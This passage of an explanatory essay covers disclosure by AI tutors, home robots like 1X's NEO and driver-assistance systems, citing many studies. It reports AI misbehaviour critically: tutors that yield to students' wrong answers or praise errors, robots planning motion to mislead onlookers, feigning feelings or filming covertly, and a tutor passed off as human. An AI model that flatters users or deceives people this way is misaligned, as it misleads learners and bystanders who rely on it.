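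A shorter explanation may work better. Bahel and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hostetter and others in which a tutor for probability exercises gave a one-sentence reason to follow each suggestion. The tutor matched the sentence to whether the student cared more about learning or about finishing quickly, and students who got these sentences learned more.

### Showing students the estimate

An open learner model shows the student the tutor's current estimate of what she knows, often as a bar for each skill. The early evidence is encouraging but thin. Conati and colleagues cite Long and Aleven, who found that such a display helped students using a tutor designed to teach them to assess their own algebra skills. In a preliminary evaluation of a job-interview coach, another display seemed to improve users' view of themselves and their interview skills.

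Students can have good reason to dispute an estimate. Maya may have known how to solve the last two equations but mistyped the answers. Some designs let her change the bar herself, while others make her solve another problem to prove her case. Conati and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they couldn't change its assessment. That makes some sense, since a bar that students can raise at will is a poor measure of what they know. But if Maya can't challenge a mistake, the software may keep her on exercises she mastered weeks ago. A short test on request would let her dispute the estimate with evidence, and the software could update it by its usual method.

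The wording of the estimate matters too. The tutor in Conati and colleagues' study classified 84 per cent of students correctly in an earlier evaluation, so it mislabelled about one in six, in one direction or the other. Being labelled "lower learning" is discouraging, especially if the label is wrong. A student would find it easier to accept a message that she has reset the problem five times without pausing, and she could check it against her own memory.

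### How much help to give

A tutor has to give a student enough help that she doesn't get stuck, but not so much that she has nothing left to work out. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call this the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a wiki page from an American research centre on learning, connects it to the long dispute between advocates of direct instruction and of discovery. The page argues that neither side is simply right, because the best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and on what the student already knows. A worked solution may be what a beginner needs, but it may spoil the exercise for a student who is one step from finishing.

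Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two levels of help on nearly a thousand high-school students in maths lessons. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave answers on request. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints that teachers had designed. A third group had no AI. Everyone later took an exam without it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results relative to the group without AI:

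| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues write that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". The hints prevented that harm, but the students who got them did no better in the exam than classmates with no AI. Only the chatbot that withheld answers also had the teachers' hints, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding.

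The practice column matters for disclosure because Maya could see her practice marks more than double and conclude that she had learned twice as much. A tutor could correct this by telling her how she earned the marks, for example that she solved nine exercises but needed hints for seven.

Recent trials suggest that holding back answers isn't enough to make a tutor effective. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some used Khan Academy's practice site with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of supplying answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same site achieves without AI. Most students hardly used the tutor. The median student wrote to it in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5 per cent contained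 a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and some students just demanded the answer.

Other tutors have done worse. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 students in which randomly chosen university instructors received an AI tutor for their courses. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, perhaps because students participated less in the rest of the course. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts this with Goblins, a maths tutor for middle schools. Students who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but the more frequent users may simply have been more motivated. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the research up to August,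 concludes that they do under certain conditions.

The clearest success so far came from a tutor that stepped in after every mistake. Asher and colleagues had 400 adults write equations for fences, such as one around a yard with a 10-foot gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation, and a third saw both of these plus an explanation of their own mistake. The fourth group had to talk to an AI tutor that withheld the equation and asked questions. When one man left out a side of the fence, the tutor asked what the perimeter would be without the gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side, and he worked out the equation himself.

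The tutor led students to the right answer after 64 per cent of their mistakes. On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read explanations, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They did no better on other kinds of problem. They found their sessions less frustrating, but the sessions took almost twice as long, so extra practice time may explain some of the gain.

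The personalised explanations worked no better than the general one, and neither reliably beat the bare answer. People still rated feedback with explanations as more helpful. Tintarev and Masthoff found the same gap between liking an explanation and benefiting from it in their work on films and cameras. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) also reports the most encouraging results when AI help was built into the practice routine, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

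### Saying that there is an answer to withhold

A tutor can refuse to give an answer without deceiving the student. If it implies that it can't solve the equation when it can, it misleads Maya, and she may give up on a tutor that could have helped her. If it says that it will guide her to the answer instead of giving it, she can decide whether to keep trying or ask her teacher. She needs to know this rule to make that decision, and knowing it doesn't spoil the exercise.

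In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of notice on 199 computer science students at a Canadian university. Before using a GPT-4 tutor, some students read its full instructions, others read a summary of the tutor's goals and its rule against giving direct solutions, and a third group read an unrelated text. Students who saw the full instructions were less likely to paste in the assignment question word for word. Neither notice significantly changed students' marks. Both raised expectations, and students who had read either one were more disappointed with the tutor afterwards. A notice should therefore make only modest claims about how much the tutor can help.

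The best objection is that students will exploit the rule. Asher and colleagues' tutor gave the correct equation after six replies, and a student who knew that could type six random guesses to get it. The operator can avoid this by telling students that the answer comes after serious attempts, without saying how many. It should also make sure the tutor eventually gives the answer, because a student who leaves without it may not correct her mistake.

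A tutoring system may hold back answers to help students learn, but that doesn't justify hiding other things from them. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in five British secondary schools in which a platform presented its chat tutor to students as human, although AI drafted the messages and an expert checked each one before sending it. This presumably kept the comparison with human tutors fair. Outside an experiment, students have the same claim as a restaurant employee to know that software is composing the messages, and telling them wouldn't give away any answers.

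### When the tutor is wrong

*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers configured, distinguishes two errors that could easily mislead a student. In a missed error, the chatbot congratulates a student who writes that 7 × 8 = 54. In a false error, it rejects a valid proof for differing from the model answer.

A student may catch the second kind if she is confident in her work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, predicts that most students would notice if the tutor marked €0.30 as wrong because the answer key said 30 cents. Convincing but false explanations of a concept are much harder to detect.

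For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to 177 people. The learners had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, with a small bonus for using the button. They had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who met the errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who didn't.

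Many people checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, but beginners often know too little to notice a conflict. People who knew less about the subject were harmed most. Written explanations can make this worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging tutors' replies rejected wrong AI advice less often when it included a written argument.

Because the researchers planted these errors, the study doesn't show how often tutors make them. No More Marking, a British assessment organisation, discusses a trial with about one error per thousand messages, in which a human supervisor removed all the errors. It estimates that at that rate, a student who used such a tutor in every maths lesson might see 12 errors a year. Some students may see more than others. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) reports a test of five models whose accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points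 when the student suggested a wrong answer. Newer models may be less suggestible, but the test implies that tutors are least likely to correct the students who most need it.

The usual remedy is a line saying that the AI can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo. The tutor featured a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance, while the rest read only that they should pay attention to his messages. The warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step, against 0.75) but made about as many errors as the others. Maddox's hints contained no mistakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning would help pupils catch one.

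Bo and colleagues ran a more realistic test by accident when their tutor gave poor help with a hard question. After using it, students lost a tenth of a mark on average but became more confident in their answers. Reminders in the tutor's replies to check its work seemed to reduce reliance on the bad advice. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which a chatbot that always sounded unsure led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, with mixed effects on learning. Shorter replies helped them spot faulty logic. If the warning is always the same, Maya can't tell from it which sentence to doubt.

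The operator can do better by using ordinary software to check whatever it can. Asher and colleagues' program tested whether two equations were equivalent, so it accepted a correct answer in any algebraic form. A tutor could tell Maya when software has confirmed her result and when an explanation comes from the language model alone, and link to the relevant textbook page. The warning should also depend on the subject. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that AI answers were highly accurate in a Python course but less accurate in game theory, particularly on harder questions.

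Some errors will still get through, and Li, Song and colleagues found that undetected errors also damaged learners' belief in their own ability. A student who fails a problem because of a false explanation will probably blame herself. The operator has a record of every conversation, so it can find the students who received an explanation later found to be wrong, send them the correction, and tell them that the tutor made the mistake.

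## A home robot that a remote worker may be steering

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Fortune (2025) reported that if a chore is too hard for NEO's software, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can control the robot and see through its cameras. Someone watching NEO fold a jumper can't tell whether software or an employee is controlling it. Meta created a similar problem when its contractors made phone calls for Muse, although those contractors couldn't see inside users' homes.

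### What 1X told buyers

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, told customers that they could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it didn't know. It didn't mention that the Expert would see inside the home. 1X's order page, *NEO*, says the Expert can "remotely supervise" NEO's actions.

Both descriptions suggest that the robot does the work while a person watches it. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO, it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. But a remote worker performed all of these tasks, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

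Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, was more direct in interviews, saying that remote workers would do much of the work at first and that early buyers had to accept that an employee could see them and their homes. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that buyers would have to agree to this in a contract. Customers who followed the press coverage therefore knew more than those who read only the announcement.

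1X also promised owners some control. The owner chooses the chore and the time in an app, and the worker connects only then and only with permission. The owner can also put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the worker's view. A glowing ring on the robot's head shows that a session is under way.

Customers have had little chance to test these promises. On 3 November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming", though Børnich had promised to put robots in homes before the end of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that robots from 1X's new factory were going first to the company's own testing programmes, including tests in homes.

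1X's claims about NEO's abilities have changed more than the evidence for them. In January 2026, a 1X press release announced new software that would let NEO act "across countless scenarios". But in April, eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) predicted that remote workers would still control the first robots part of the time. In July, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration video. Someone who ordered a NEO at launch still can't know how much housework it will do by itself.

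Like 1X, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree relies on remote workers. It tells customers that most tasks will need remote control while its robots learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

### Who is in control, and what the robot records

People can't tell by looking at a robot like NEO who is controlling it, what it is recording, or what it can do on its own.

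Whoever or whatever is choosing the robot's movements at a given moment is in control of it. With NEO, that could be the software, a 1X employee, or the owner, who can steer it from anywhere with the app and a headset. People behave differently in front of a person than in front of a machine. They may not want to undress or argue about money while a stranger is watching, even if they wouldn't mind a robot in the room.

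The owner knows about a session because she scheduled it, but her children, guests and cleaner may not. A robot can upset people even when someone they know is steering it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) describes how its reporter once drove a remote-controlled robot around his own house, which "freaked out" his family.

A glowing ring is a weak way to tell guests that a remote worker is controlling NEO. According to the order page, the rings also show the robot's battery level and whether it is paying attention, so a guest who notices the light has to know what it means. A spoken sentence at the start of the session would be clearer, such as "A 1X employee is now controlling the robot and can see through its cameras." Software should repeat it when someone new enters the room, just as a phone assistant should identify itself again when a colleague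 takes the phone. Passengers in driverless taxis have a similar interest in knowing when remote staff are involved.

The Robot Report argued in November 2025 that 1X would need to be upfront about remote control but also protect the remote workers' anonymity. 1X can do both, because the household needs to know that a person is watching and which company is responsible for that person, but not the worker's name.

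A robot can store everything it records even when nobody is steering it, and a worker can watch live video without anyone storing it. An owner therefore needs to know, separately from whether a worker is steering, what the cameras and microphones pick up, what leaves the house, how long the company keeps it, who can see it, and whether the company trains software on it. Blurring a face in the worker's headset doesn't by itself remove the face from a recording.

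1X's answers are hard to reconcile. In an FAQ that TechRadar quotes, the company says it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO but doesn't sell the data or build a profile of the owner, who "can always opt out". Børnich, however, has said that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data, and early buyers must let employees see inside their homes. An owner could reasonably ask whether opting out stops 1X from viewing her home, from storing the data or only from training on it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich sees privacy as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data the owner gives up. This would be fair if the owner knew what each step on the scale reveals and what she gets in return.

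She also needs these answers before the first session. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". McGee added that a subpoena, a search warrant or a hack could expose data that the owner thought was private.

A robot can record without moving, so people may not realise that it is recording. Koetsier describes a video in which a NEO head with no body found a film and played it on the television when someone asked. 1X employees were already using such heads to control their homes. A complete NEO standing still has the same cameras and microphones, and it can only recognise that someone is addressing it if its microphones are already picking up speech.

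### What the robot can do alone

1X says NEO will arrive with "basic autonomy", which includes opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off lights. The owner needs more detail to decide whether to leave the robot alone with a task, watch it, or let a remote worker steer it.

The robot could describe its abilities at the start. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 120 people visited a mock restaurant where a humanoid robot seated them and took their orders. Each person had three conversations with the robot, which behaved in one of three ways. The basic version just apologised when something went wrong. The second told the guest what it had understood and what it had expected to hear, but only after it detected a problem. The third began by saying that it would seat the guest and take the order, and that it might have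 trouble understanding, in which case the guest should repeat the information.

The researchers analysed answers from 113 people. Guests enjoyed the robot that introduced its abilities more than the basic one (3.93 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale) and were keener to use it again. They did not rate it significantly higher for ease of use or for trust in its performance.

They did speak to it at greater length. In the first conversation they used 4.6 words per turn, compared with 3.9 for the basic robot, and by the third they used 8.2, compared with 6.9. One guest of the basic robot just said "Pizza", while a guest of the other explained that a friend was vegan and gluten-free and asked what the restaurant had for them. This is slightly odd, because the robot had told guests that it worked best if they stuck to the flow of the conversation. Perhaps they heard it speak at length and assumed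 it could follow long sentences.

The introduction helped most when the robot failed to detect a guest's speech. Guests who had heard the introduction repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while guests of the basic robot seemed confused and waited. The version that explained problems as they arose didn't help in these cases, because it hadn't detected that anyone had spoken.

A waiter robot can describe its few abilities in a short speech, but people will ask a general-purpose home robot to do things that nobody has tested. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied what people want to know before letting a robot try such tasks. They showed 112 people online real results for 16 kitchen tasks, mostly performed by robot arms, and later excluded 11 participants. Before each task, participants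 saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none. They then watched a video in which the robot succeeded or failed, with probabilities based on its real results.

The examples below are for a request to move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

| Information | Example | Participants who found this kind useful |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's estimate of its chance of success | It will succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
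| The robot's estimate of how it may fail | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Its record on a similar task | It succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| How it failed at a similar task | It gripped a can, then stopped before putting it in the refrigerator | 71% |

People interpreted success rates much as engineers do, and felt more comfortable with the robot when the rates were high. Descriptions of failures didn't make them more comfortable, but the descriptions can still be useful. An owner who knows that the robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it.

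The robot's own estimate was the only information that significantly improved people's predictions. Those who saw it were right 61.9 per cent of the time, but the robots succeeded on about 66 per cent of attempts, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. The researchers inferred the predictions from a question about confidence and counted a neutral answer as predicting failure, which may have lowered the measured accuracy.

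The estimates were also more reliable than a real robot's would be, because Sheidlower and colleagues used measured success rates and presented them as the robot's estimates. Even so, people seemed overconfident. When they were most certain that the robot would succeed, its average estimated chance of success was about 76 per cent.

When asked what else would help, 38 participants wanted more of the same kinds of information. Thirty-one brought up the task, including how difficult it would be for a robot, and eight wanted to know how fast the robot worked. Others asked how bad a failure would be and whether the robot could recover from one. The researchers also had 14 people watch a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, sometimes dropping them. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic floor, and another asked whether a failure would damage "anything or anyone". A success rate doesn't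 show how much damage a failure would do, because a robot that drops one towel in ten has the same rate as one that drops one glass in ten.

A company that uses remote workers also has to decide what counts as a success. If NEO finishes 95 per cent of its chores because an employee takes over the difficult ones, that figure measures the robot and the employee together. An owner who doesn't want strangers steering a robot in her home needs to know what share of chores the software finishes on its own.

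### Showing where an arm is going

A robot that describes its abilities before a task must also make clear what it is doing while it works. Someone unloading a dishwasher beside a robot needs to know which cup it is reaching for so that their hands don't collide. Announcing every movement would be slow and tiresome, so researchers have looked for ways to make the movement itself informative.

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people easily confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A predictable path is one with a high *P*(path | *G*), the probability of the path given the goal *G*. A legible path soon produces a high *P*(*G* | path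 so far), the probability of the goal given the movement up to now. Bayes' rule connects the two:

*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(path so far | *G*) × *P*(*G*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *P*(*G*) is how likely the onlooker thought goal *G* was before the robot moved. The model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a movement counts as evidence for the goals it leads to efficiently.

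Suppose two cups stand side by side, the robot is reaching for the right one, and the onlooker thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target. If the hand goes straight towards the right cup, its path at first is nearly the same as the path to the left cup. A quarter of the way there, the movement might be 1.5 times as likely if the target is the right cup as it would be if the target were the left. The onlooker's probability for the right cup is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60 per cent. If the hand instead swings out to the right, the movement might be four times as likely, which gives 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. The curved path is longer and less predictable, but it reveals the target sooner.

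Dragan and colleagues scored legibility by averaging this probability over the movement, with more weight on the early part. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, a straight path with probabilities of 60, 75 and 95 per cent would score 71, and a curved path with probabilities of 80, 90 and 98 per cent would score 86.

In their experiments, people watched videos of a reaching movement and stopped each video once they thought they knew the goal. The results broadly supported the distinction, and movements designed to be legible generally revealed the goal sooner. In later work, Dragan and colleagues found that people preparing drinks with a robot coordinated with it better when its movements were legible.

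If a robot exaggerates its movement too much and its hand swings too wide, the onlooker may think that the hand is heading for something else or that the robot is faulty. The method also assumes that the software knows which goals the onlooker has in mind, which is easier with two cups than in a cluttered kitchen. When a remote worker is steering, the robot's arm follows the worker's hands, so it may never take the path that the designers made legible.

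### Explaining a fault so that someone can fix it

When a home robot gets stuck, the person best placed to help is often nearby and knows nothing about robotics. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova tested which explanations help such a person work out what went wrong and what to do about it.

Their robot picked up and moved household objects. Some explanations named only the action that had failed, such as picking up a cup. Others added the context, meaning the circumstance that caused the failure, and some also gave the robot's earlier successful steps. An explanation with all three might tell the user that the robot found the cup on the counter but couldn't pick it up because it was too far away. Explanations that combined context and history helped untrained people most in identifying the fault and choosing a remedy.

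"I could not pick up the cup" only repeats what the user can already see. If the robot also gives the cause, she knows to move the cup closer, and if it gives the history, she knows that it has recognised the right cup and she needn't check. Das and colleagues then trained a model to write such explanations. In an office that the model hadn't encountered in training, its explanations worked as well as the ones the researchers had written by hand. However, a user who chooses the right remedy may still fail to carry it out, and a real kitchen can produce faults that the designers never listed.

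Later work suggests that no single explanation suits every fault. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Parag Khanna and colleagues (2023) had people fill a shelf together with a robot that sometimes needed their help. Whether people solved the problem depended on both the type of failure and how much the robot explained. Their satisfaction with an explanation also depended on what the robot had already told them, so it may not be worthwhile to repeat the full explanation every time the robot drops a box.

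Reimann and colleagues cite a study by Gregory LeMasurier and others, which found that people preferred a robot that explained a problem in advance to one that explained it after failing, and considered the first robot more intelligent and trustworthy. An advance warning also gives the user time to move a cup before the robot knocks it over.

Newer systems rely on language models. REFLECT, which Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song presented in 2023, turns a robot's camera images, sounds and internal data into a written summary. A language model uses the summary to explain the failure and plan a correction. This could cover many more faults than a fixed list, but the model may also give a plausible but wrong cause. The user can easily check whether a cup is out of reach, but a worn motor is hard for her to check.

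When a robot like NEO explains a failure well, it also helps protect its owner's privacy. If the robot reports only that it can't load the dishwasher, the owner's obvious next step is to call a remote worker. If she learns that a plate is blocking the lower rack, she can move it herself, and nobody else has to look into her kitchen. The robot should therefore explain the fault before offering her an Expert session.

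### Robots that hide an ability or feign a feeling

Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Srinivasa showed in 2014 that a robot can also use the mathematics of legible motion to choose movements that lead an onlooker to infer the wrong goal. Such deception might be fun in a game, but in a home, how people judge it depends on what it conceals.

The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, give the impression of a feeling or ability it doesn't have, or conceal an ability it does have. In *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors* (2024), Andres Rosero and colleagues tested how people react to each kind. They asked 498 people to each read one of three stories and say whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive and whether anything could justify it.

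| Story | What the deception concerns | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot lies to a woman with Alzheimer's disease, telling her that her late husband will be home soon | The outside world | Most approval |
| A robot working in a shop complains of pain while moving furniture | A feeling it doesn't have | More disapproval; about half thought it unjustifiable |
| A cleaning robot films a visitor without telling her | An ability she doesn't know about | Most disapproval; most thought it unjustifiable |

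People who accepted the lie to the patient generally said that it spared her pain. Some readers suggested that the cleaning robot might be filming for security, but most rejected that excuse. Readers tended to blame the developer or owner for deceptions they considered unacceptable. That makes sense for the cleaning robot, since somebody decided to install the camera and not disclose it.

The participants only read about robots, and they might react differently to one they had lived with and grown fond of. They also judged the lie to the patient as outsiders. Her own view is harder to obtain, and some people would rather know the truth even if it hurts. The strong reaction to hidden filming is more relevant to a robot like NEO, because any visitor could be filmed without knowing it if the owner forgets to mention the cameras.

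A robot's feigned feelings can change what people do. If a robot complains that a box is hurting its arm, a kind person may carry the box herself. If it seems fond of her, she may tell it more. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users on their wellbeing. One participant warned that "affection won't be returned", and another feared that users would trust the robot too much and give away personal information. The paper also cites a study in which people told a robot more about their lives when they felt stressed or lonely. Lonely owners may therefore reveal the most to a robot, and the company can keep its recordings.

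A robot can still have an expressive face and gestures. Drooping when its battery is low quickly shows people something true about the machine, whereas complaining of pain it doesn't feel misleads them. Designers could ask which fact about the robot each expression is meant to show, since an expression that shows none is there to influence the user.

### A standard with graded levels

Alan Winfield, Serena Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency*, tried to turn duties like these into something that an assessor can check. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, has since adopted the proposal as IEEE 7001-2021. It uses "transparency" broadly, for disclosure in general. It sets separate levels for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, because each needs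 different information. For users, the levels above zero are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with the general principles of operation and examples of expected behaviour |
| 2 | Interactive training material that lets her rehearse using the system |
| 3 | A brief, immediate answer when she asks what the system just did and why |
| 4 | A brief, immediate answer when she asks what it would do in a given situation |
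| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to what she needs to know |

The standard doesn't require products to reach a particular level. A manufacturer or buyer can specify a level for each group, and an assessor can check whether the system meets it. This flexibility suits robots, since a vacuum cleaner needs a lower level than a machine that lifts an elderly person out of bed. But a company could also follow the standard and choose a low level.

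Level 5 isn't necessarily the best target either, because people may tire of constant updates as they do of approval requests. For a home robot, levels 3 and 4 seem more useful. An owner who can ask what NEO would do if it dropped a glass gets the kind of information that Sheidlower and colleagues' participants asked for, before deciding whether to leave the room.

The international safety standard for personal care robots doesn't appear to cover psychological and emotional harm, according to Axelsson and colleagues, who also cite a finding that there is little regulation of robots in private homes. The user levels in IEEE 7001 cover how the system behaves but not whether a person is controlling it. A robot could reach level 3 by explaining why a glass is now on the top shelf, even if a worker in a headset put it there, but 1X would still have to tell the owner about the worker.

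## A car that may hand the driving back

A driver needs to know whether she or the car is supposed to be driving, just as someone living with a home robot needs to know whether software or an employee is steering it. At 120 kilometres an hour, the car travels 33 metres for every second that she is mistaken.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which this section calls driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road and deal with anything the car misses. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving these systems, states that "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

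At Level 3, the software does all the driving under certain conditions. The person may look away but must be ready to take over when the car signals, so the taxonomy in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) calls her a fallback-ready user. In the example in FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a car is driving itself through a motorway traffic jam when it reaches emergency crews directing all traffic to the exit after a crash. The car signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and she becomes the driver. Levels 4 and 5 don't depend on anyone taking over, so a passenger in a driverless taxi needn't know how to drive.

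An assistance system can miss a hazard without detecting the failure, so the driver can't count on a warning and has to know beforehand what the car may fail to react to. A Level 3 system has to detect when it is reaching its limits and request a takeover early enough for the user to respond. Its user can know less about those limits, but she must recognise the request and know how long she has to respond.

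| What she needs to know | Driver assistance | Automated driving with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode is on | Whether the car is steering and controlling its speed, or has stopped doing either | Whether the software is doing all the driving or only assisting |
| What is expected of her | To watch the road, and to hold the wheel unless the mode is hands-free | To stay awake, in the driver's seat and ready to respond |
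| Where the limits lie | Any hazard that the car may not react to | Where a request is likely, such as the end of the motorway |
| How long she has | Until the car reaches the hazard | Until the car gives up waiting and tries to stop safely |

Mode confusion occurs when a driver believes the car is in one mode but it is in another. It is a particular risk when the car can switch modes by itself. Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Ford Mustang Mach-E switches out of hands-free mode if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. The icon on the instrument panel changes, but the first warning to hold the wheel comes only after 15 seconds without pressure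 on it. A driver who overlooks the icon could travel more than 500 metres in that time.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, in hands-free mode. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda at the last moment, but neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered away. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (about 120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver.

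The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had probably been distracted by the navigation system and had relied too heavily on the automation. It also blamed the Ford's failure to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position. The Honda's driver was impaired by alcohol, which may be why the car had stopped there.

Mach-E drivers could tell which of the two BlueCruise modes was on from icons on the instrument panel, and could read in the owner's manual that they had to keep their eyes on the road at all times. But the manual didn't mention that above 65 mph, the cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for a bridge could cause a crash. Hands-free mode still works up to 80 mph.

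Studying the manual might even have made a driver overconfident. According to the NTSB, the manual said that the separate emergency braking system detected both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect that system to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed and at night.

Another sentence in the manual probably would not have saved the Honda's driver, since a driver looking at a navigation screen is already ignoring the manual's plainest instruction. The decision point came well before the collision, when the Ford's driver chose to look away. A display could have supplied the missing fact at that moment, because the car always measures its own speed. But a warning that came on above 65 mph would stay lit for most of a motorway journey, and drivers would soon stop noticing it, much as programmers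 stop reading approval requests.

In its six new recommendations, the board concentrated on the design of the car and how it monitors the driver, and did not ask Ford for a better manual. The Mach-E warned drivers once they had looked away for five seconds straight, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer, and the San Antonio driver had been glancing back and forth. The board asked Ford to have its new cars add up short distractions over a longer period and give alerts that drivers can hear or feel as well as see. It also wanted emergency braking, which drivers could turn off, to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would include maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. That would deal with the 65 mph problem directly by removing the limit that drivers didn't know about.

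The board investigated a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, that killed two people. The driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone, and the car's camera couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. According to KSAT's *NTSB says overreliance of a semi-autonomous vehicle caused 2024 deadly crash* (2026), the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called such systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

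### What manufacturers may call these systems

Many drivers never open the manual. They learn what a system does from its name and advertising. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from describing an assistance system "in a manner that would mislead the customer" about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. The regulation doesn't list forbidden names, but its introduction advises manufacturers against marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading, so the same name could be acceptable in one country and not in another.

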